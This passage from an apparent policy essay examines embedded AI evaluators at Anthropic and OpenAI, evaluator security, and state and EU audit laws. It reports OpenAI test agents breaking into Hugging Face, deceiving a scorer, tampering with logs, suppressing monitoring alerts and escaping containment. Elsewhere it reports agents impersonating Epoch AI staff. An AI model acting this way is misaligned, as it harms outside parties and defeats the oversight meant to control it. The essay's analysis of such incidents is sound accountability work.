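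An evaluator may need to write about the same trade secrets that a company wants to protect. For example, a new training method might make a model better at programming but also more likely to hide its mistakes. The developer would want to keep the method secret, and a report that left it out could describe the hidden mistakes but not explain them.

By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the open letter on minimum conditions, whose demands also include broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day.

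### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which CNA described on 15 October.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

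METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, material protected by lawyer–client privilege and details of model architecture are off limits.

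The exclusion for customer data protects people outside the company and should hinder METR's work little. The exclusion for architecture may matter more, because evaluators rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and a design change that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken that check. METR might see the effect in its tests without being able to find the cause.

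Anthropic cannot veto METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. If METR publicly objects, readers will know that an informed outsider disagreed with the redaction and can ask Anthropic about it.

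SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A new evaluator may well misread unfamiliar data, so early comments from the company are useful, but they would be enough to correct errors without an approval requirement. Because Anthropic controls both approval and promotion, a first-tier evaluator has a reason to avoid harsh findings.

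Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas a regulator sends the bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised another objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave much unreviewed. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures established over decades. John Strand, who owns another security company, called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week.

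Krell is probably right that six people cannot examine everything, but they do not have to, because they can choose where to look without telling the company in advance. An employee who wants to hide a bad result therefore cannot count on the team missing it. This benefit depends on the team having access to far more than it reads.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said these include access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and monitoring systems. The published terms for Transluce and Apollo are detailed enough to show how an evaluation proceeds from scope to report.

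In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI runs after post-training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). This scope allows Transluce to judge the quality of the tests but not whether managers acted on the results. The two organisations intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, which would also cover how results inform decisions to release a model.

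OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's team before work begins, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are sensible, although a company could use the same power to exclude a known critic. The team then works at OpenAI, using devices and computing power that the company supplies, and Transluce takes no payment.

The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use only, and can read their raw chains of thought. It will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documentation, the company's written argument that a system is safe enough. On the scale proposed by Charnock and colleagues, reading transcripts belongs to the highest level of access, while querying models and reading their reasoning belong to the lowest.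 Six weeks is about 30 business days, more than the scale's minimum of 20, but this period includes the end-of-year holidays.

Transluce can make further requests during its work, and OpenAI decides each one. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This may be the most useful term in the agreement. An outsider could never list everything a company has withheld, but a list of refused requests at least shows where the evaluator thought it was worth looking.

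Apollo's rules on talking to staff are the most explicit. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and may speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not authorised approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to raise a concern about the company with an assessor in confidence.

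*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes another rule, under which Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that OpenAI had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, and no document confirmed this, Apollo would ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means that the public would not learn about an unrecorded decision unless OpenAI confirmed it.

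Transluce has editorial control of its report while drafting it. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives. If those routes fail, it can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI sees the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns, because the purpose of embedding is to see what is not public. Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger on this point because it limits redactions to narrow categories set in advance. Transluce may, however, say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has the additional protection that OpenAI has agreed not to request a redaction simply because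 a finding is unfavourable, but the company may still redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that this could make it hard for third parties to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was one of these, so the public would not learn what Transluce found about it. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This makes the committee the forum in Bovens's terms, and it can question the executives. Whether this arrangement holds OpenAI accountable to anyone outside the company depends on what the committee does with the findings.

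OpenAI has given less detail about the other two agreements. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. It may set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring system, depends on an agreement about its scope. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will watch training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Its work is closer to supplying outside expertise, the third function on the Frontier Model Forum's list, than to checking the company. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

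| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for risk-assessment staff | Selected models, checkpoints and training records, for four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documentation | One large training run and its monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
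| Exclusions | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Whatever OpenAI declines on request | Everything outside the agreed run | Not reported |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share as with a colleague | Staff authorised by OpenAI | Researchers who can provide context | Not reported | Not reported |
| Redaction | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for any non-public information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
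| May the evaluator say so? | Yes, and whether it was justified | Yes, and how it affected the conclusions | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions | No specific term reported | No specific term reported |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also differ widely in scope. At Anthropic, METR can investigate any question outside three excluded subjects. At OpenAI, its access is limited to one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had outlined in its proposal for assessing alignment, which envisaged a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example.

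Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. People write things in such messages that they would leave out of a formal document. An assessor who could search them before the Hugging Face intrusion might have connected the warnings that different teams had seen, without having to know which documents existed and request them by name.

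In thezvi's view, an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and none of the four assessments covers this. Transluce's planned second assessment would partly do so if OpenAI agrees to it. Meanwhile, the assessors will mostly study what models do and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors detect it. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards and whether any tried to during internal use. This research is valuable, but it is very different from questioning the people who decided to let the July tests continue.

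According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks evaluators would need the same access as employees for an evaluation to be truly independent, including access to any relevant records a developer might try to hide. Apollo accepted less access for the pilot, which it called an ambitious first step. An evaluator that refused imperfect terms would have learned nothing, and the developer might have found a more compliant one.

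OpenAI answered the criticism by pointing out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. These replies are accurate as far as anyone outside can tell, but they do not explain why Altman promised more. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi observed that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

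The most vocal critics include three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

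The reason for the dismissals is less clear. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety, and he takes no position on whether that was justified. A company has to be able to act against employees who leak secrets, and dismissed employees may judge a former employer harshly. But even if the dismissals were fair, other staff may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything they are not sure they may share, so an agreement should set out in advance what employees can tell evaluators without risking their jobs.

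Nobody can yet judge these arrangements by their results. Transluce had not started when the agreements became public. As of 23 November, the newest item on METR's list of publications was a 5 November review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, which is the older kind of work, a comment on the company's own document. METR has promised to openly describe the scope, access and limitations of its report on Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

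### Keeping secrets and containing tests

Developers that restrict evaluators' access for security reasons have legitimate concerns. Evaluators hold unreleased models, versions without safeguards and details of companies' plans, which makes them attractive targets for anyone who wants to steal from several developers at once. Tlaie and Farrell argued in 2025 that deeper access needs both technical and legal safeguards, to protect evaluators as well as developers' data. Technical safeguards make theft harder. Legal safeguards, such as non-disclosure agreements, deter evaluators from leaking and let developers seek damages afterwards, but they don't prevent theft by outsiders.

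METR has described both its security measures and its failures. It requires staff to log in with strong authentication that protects against stolen passwords, and most of its services accept only approved devices (METR, 2026). Researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to study. METR sorts its data into four levels, from published results to highly sensitive information such as model architectures, release dates and internal incidents, and keeps the two most sensitive levels behind information barriers.

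These defences did not prevent two incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written app silently turned off its login check, leaving the app exposed to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app, asked one of the agents for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits on public models.

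METR was slow to notice the theft because its tests use huge volumes of text and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to attract attention, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public tool, and a bug made unpublished data accessible. Someone had also put data from sensitive models into that database by mistake. METR paid a reward to the independent security researcher who found and reported the bug. It believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security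 and separated its public services from its internal systems.

Embedding reduces this risk because the material can stay on the developer's machines. In the summer project at OpenAI, the evaluators' devices never left the building, so a break-in at METR's office would not have exposed the material. But embedding also lets the developer see much of what the evaluators do. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would have company employees observe embedded teams as they work. Observers might prevent leaks, but few employees would criticise a manager to an evaluator in front of them.

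METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the proposed ban on working at two developers at once would work for METR only if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations. METR would then need barriers between its two teams and could not freely compare what they had learned. That would be a loss, since few other outsiders can compare the two companies' practices from the inside.

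Tests can also harm people who have no part in them. In October, agents impersonated Epoch AI's staff during an evaluation that involved an outside firm. METR said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. An initial scan could miss agents that covered their tracks, and METR has warned that AI systems could do this.

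Evaluators who run agents inside a developer's systems depend on the developer's containment, which failed at OpenAI in July. Confidentiality clauses don't protect outside companies, such as Hugging Face, that a test could harm without their knowledge. Agreements between evaluators and developers could protect outsiders if they specified who has the authority to stop a test and how quickly someone must warn the people affected.

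## What the law requires and what follows a bad finding

A contract with an evaluator can settle who may stop a test, but the developer can refuse to sign the next one. Only a law can require developers to accept examination, and few laws do so yet. The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator power over developers, and Illinois is the first American state to require them to hire auditors.

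| Law | Whom it covers | Outside evaluation | What the public gets | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | A commitment for those who sign the Code, with two exceptions | Summaries, in some cases | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine the provider |
| Illinois | Developers above a compute and a revenue threshold | A yearly audit from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
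| California | AI auditors | None required | A register of auditors | The state can remove the auditor |
| New York | Large frontier developers | None required | Safety plans and transparency reports | Civil fines for breaking the law's own rules |

### The European Union

The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It imposes more on providers of models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though compute is a weak measure of danger. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not specify who does the testing, so a provider could do all of it in-house.

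The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others can show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

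Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if, for the risk in question, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. They may also skip it if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Soder and Oueslati had argued for an exemption only when a four-week search found nobody.

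The provider makes the first judgement in both cases. A provider that offers evaluators only a few days and insists on heavy redaction might get no applicants and then rely on the exception. The AI Office could object that the search was not genuine, but it would have to examine how the provider conducted it.

The Code also covers the period after release. Signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available to them. They agree not to retaliate, by lawsuit or by technical means, against evaluators who test in good faith and handle sensitive data responsibly. Evaluators may normally publish within 30 business days. These terms come close to the safe harbour that researchers wanted in 2024. But each signatory writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so evaluators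 it has not chosen benefit less.

The AI Office receives each signatory's unredacted safety framework within five business days of its completion. The public gets only high-level summaries, and only when publishing them would help reduce risk. This division is defensible because a regulator can question the company about material that would be dangerous to publish, but it requires outsiders to trust the regulator to ask.

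Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, including their source code, and to order a recall. It may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. On paper, the Commission is a complete forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question, judge and punish.

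Models released before August 2025 do not have to comply with the Act until August 2027. The Act applies only when a provider places a model on the European market, so a research model that never leaves the company, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, probably falls outside it.

### Illinois: an audit of promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), five days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, defended it as a matter of public trust, comparing it to the safeguards that let people rely on cars, electricity and air travel.

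The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an AI system that attacks or commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

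Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these duties. The auditor mainly judges whether the company kept its own promises and whether its internal controls work, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. Most evaluations of frontier models have not examined these questions. The audit does not have to include testing a model.

Much therefore depends on what the company promises. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, and another's commits it to "consider appropriate steps". If staff at both companies notice such an agent and let the test run on, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, only the first developer has broken its framework, so an audit of this kind could reward vague commitments. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover ten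 topics, including risks from internal use and the company's use of outside assessors, and by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Auditors must have access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may make them work on its premises, restrict their note-taking and forbid them to copy or remove material. Embedded evaluators have accepted similar terms, except that here the developer cannot refuse an audit altogether.

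The rules on independence are less detailed. The developer picks and may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have "a financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define that phrase. It clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a large commercial partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Officials may not see much more than the public does. The Act entitles the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency to the report "with redactions", although it also exempts unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests,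 which implies that these offices could obtain one. An official who suspects that a company has redacted a bad finding as a trade secret might have to go to court to find out.

A bad audit does not itself carry a penalty. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for the Act's main penalties, would have to show that the company had failed to follow its framework, made a false statement or breached another duty listed in the Act. The maximum in such a suit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The emergency management agency can impose smaller penalties after a hearing, but only over unpaid fees and the yearly disclosure statement, which covers matters such as ownership and contacts. Even for the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. Publicity and the reactions of customers and insurers would probably matter more to a large developer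 than the fine.

Developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside of tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer and tamper with logs during a test designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident had to be reported.

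Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty covers unreleased systems, which most rules do not, and it would have been more useful in the weeks before the intrusion.

The Act also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Outside auditors most need to hear from staff about problems such as skipped tests, but they are not on that list, so an engineer who told them might have to rely on other laws for protection.

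### California and New York

California's *SB 813*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, misstatements or security lapses. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit in order to operate. The California State Senate press release calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

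A companion law creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of a company's controls under state AI law without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must decline work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This test is broader than the Illinois one and more likely to cover a consulting firm that also sells the developer's products.

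Lawmakers weakened the register's rules between drafts. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. In the final digest, the explicit ban on seeking or accepting a job with a client applies only during the audit, so an auditor can still write a lenient report and apply for work there the next month.

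New York dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version of its RAISE Act and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act still requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. New York could therefore have a specialised supervisor with no audit reports to review, whereas in Illinois a general emergency agency will receive such reports.

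The three states otherwise agree on most definitions and duties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", a national standard that grows out of state laws. Companies have an interest in that outcome if the common standard is mild.

### The White House Accord

No federal statute requires outside evaluation of frontier models, and Congress has not passed proposals such as the FRONTIER Act. The nearest substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

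The promise has still had some effect. According to ITPro, OpenAI cited it when announcing its November assessments and described it as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". But each company can interpret the promise for itself, and a company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would face only embarrassment.

The companies cannot use the Accord to avoid the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, but only if the federal document requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The Accord does not meet that condition because it is a voluntary promise.

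### A precedent from social media

The EU already requires yearly audits in a field where companies know far more than their auditors. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has one month to explain how it will fix the problems or why it will not. It must then publish the audit report and its reply, with confidential material removed.

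The platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting firms. The results were more critical than sceptics of paid auditors might expect. A single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so several platforms received negative opinions even though the auditors found that they met most of their duties. Readers could see which duties the outside auditors thought each company had failed.

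The DSA audits also have weaknesses. Many of the DSA's duties are broad, such as reducing risks to public debate or to children, and the platforms supply the benchmarks for judging their own compliance. An auditor who starts from those benchmarks may confirm that a company followed its plan without asking whether the plan was good. Illinois auditors will face the same difficulty with developers' frameworks. Some DSA auditors also gave no conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, which left gaps where public concern was greatest.

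Johann Laux and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute warned in 2021 that a market with a few huge clients would put auditors under pressure to please them, and there are even fewer frontier developers.

The first penalty under the DSA came from the Commission's own investigation, which began before any audit report existed. The Commission opened its case against the platform X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. If the Commission moves at the same speed on AI, a case opened in August 2026 would end in 2028. DSA audits seem mainly to provide evidence each year and give companies a reason to keep records, while penalties have depended on the regulator's willingness to investigate for itself.

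### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under general law that long predates frontier AI. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety and by letting agents into other people's systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments.

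OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

California's suit against OpenAI covers conduct that existing AI laws handle badly, because it concerns an unreleased model, a test rather than a product, and what the company knew. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment while it assured the public that testing was under strict control. If the case goes forward, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and OpenAI cannot limit the other side to a list of approved employees. No evaluator has comparable powers.

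An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties, even if they were large. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be about $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or everyone who relied on one.

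Some of the evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI itself, including the figure of 80 incidents, its October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Accountability through courts can therefore discourage openness, because a company that sees a rival's disclosures used in a complaint may write fewer reports or invite evaluators in less often. Bonta in effect answers that the harm is still hard to measure because OpenAI has not been open enough. Both concerns are reasonable, and both support reporting duties that apply to every company, so that none gains by staying quiet.

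### Liability as an alternative to audits

Some opponents of mandates would let developers decide how to test their models and make them pay if they cause harm. The appeal is that a developer knows its own systems best, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent them, without having to satisfy an auditor's checklist. Courts have begun to face such claims. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that at least eight states besides California had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and adults, and that British Columbia has sued it over a mass shooting at a school.

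The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when this approach falls short. Suppose that a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would cause harm H, the developer has assets A, and victims would win compensation with probability q. A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution if

c < Δp × q × min(H, A)

Society would want the precaution whenever c < Δp × H. If H is $100 billion, A is $20 billion, q is one half and Δp is one percentage point, the precaution is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer. The developer would therefore not buy a $300 million safeguard, even though it would be worth the cost to society.

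AI makes both shortfalls plausible. The harms Illinois lawmakers had in mind could exceed what a company can pay. And q may be low, because victims often cannot tell whose AI system hurt them, as Hugging Face could not until OpenAI came forward. Liability works better for smaller harms with a clear victim, such as harm from a product that gives dangerous medical advice. A yearly audit of catastrophic risk would do little to help that victim.

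Audits and lawsuits can also strengthen each other. An audit report creates a record of what a company knew, which raises q, and the threat of a suit gives the company a reason to act on the report. It is harder to decide how far an audit should protect the company that commissioned it. An earlier draft of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also to find the easiest certifier, and injured people would have had to overcome a certificate they had no part in.

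The enacted version makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. The wording refers to the fact that an audit was done to a recognised standard, and the court decides what the audit proves. An audit therefore does not give a company immunity, so companies have much less incentive to get one. A cautious company might even see a voluntary audit as a risk, since a critical report could help the people suing it.

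### The case against mandates

Opponents of compulsory audits first object to the cost, which falls on the state as well as on developers. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 draft of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A thorough audit costing $10 million would take 2% of a developer's revenue at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, but only 0.05% at $20 billion. The cost argument is therefore weak for the largest companies and stronger for those just above the threshold. Soder and Oueslati reply that small developers gain from a mandate because they depend more on outside expertise, which would become cheaper as the market grew. Prices may fall in time, but the first companies to need an audit will pay the higher early prices.

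A second complaint is that AI audits do not yet have recognised standards. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a hearing. The objection is strong because Illinois, for example, tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well developed for company accounts but not for deciding whether a model might help someone build a weapon. Without a standard, an auditor can only report an opinion, and another auditor may reasonably disagree.

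Supporters answer that standards seldom appear before somebody needs them, and that Illinois has allowed until 2028 to develop them. Soder and Oueslati point out that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. That comparison supports requiring outside assessment more than it supports the timetable, since engineers can already agree on how much pressure a boiler must withstand. SB 813 also creates a risk by requiring that the working groups that write the rules include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies' knowledge is indispensable, but they have an interest in standards that they already meet.

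The objection that audits become box-ticking is harder to answer. Auditors who check procedures may approve a company whose paperwork is in order but whose models are dangerous. A statutory audit can also make staff more guarded, because its findings may reach an Attorney General. Evaluators such as METR have learned a good deal from employees who treated them as colleagues, and a company's lawyers might stop this if they regarded every visitor as a potential witness. The best response is to separate compulsory audits of whether a company did what it promised from research by outside specialists into what its models can do. The Illinois law does not prevent a developer from arranging both, though a company under pressure to save money could decide that the legal minimum is enough.

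The shortage of evaluators affects the mandates unequally. Illinois needs auditors for perhaps a handful of companies once a year, and much of the work is checking records and controls, which accounting firms know how to do. They would still have to hire or contract experts in frontier safety, who are scarce. The EU Code calls for more specialised testing of each model, and it makes an exception for providers that search for evaluators and find none, in recognition that the supply may run out. The exception is sensible for now, but it will be harder to justify if providers still rely on it after the market has had several years to respond.

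Companies also object to a patchwork of state laws. The objection is weaker than it sounds because the states currently use nearly the same definitions, and Illinois and California have tried to avoid duplicate work. Illinois accepts equivalent federal rules, and California lets one audit serve several purposes. The objection would be stronger if other states wrote conflicting audit requirements.

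The strongest evidence about mandates is still the experiment in Gujarat, where a legal duty to hire an auditor achieved little until the reform added random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Illinois has adopted the duty without those three features, so developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and nobody will repeat the auditors' work. The legislature could correct this by amending the Act to let the state agency assign auditors or to pay for a second team to re-check a sample of their findings. The agency can already charge developers for the cost of running the Act.

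## Accountability frameworks and black-box audits compared

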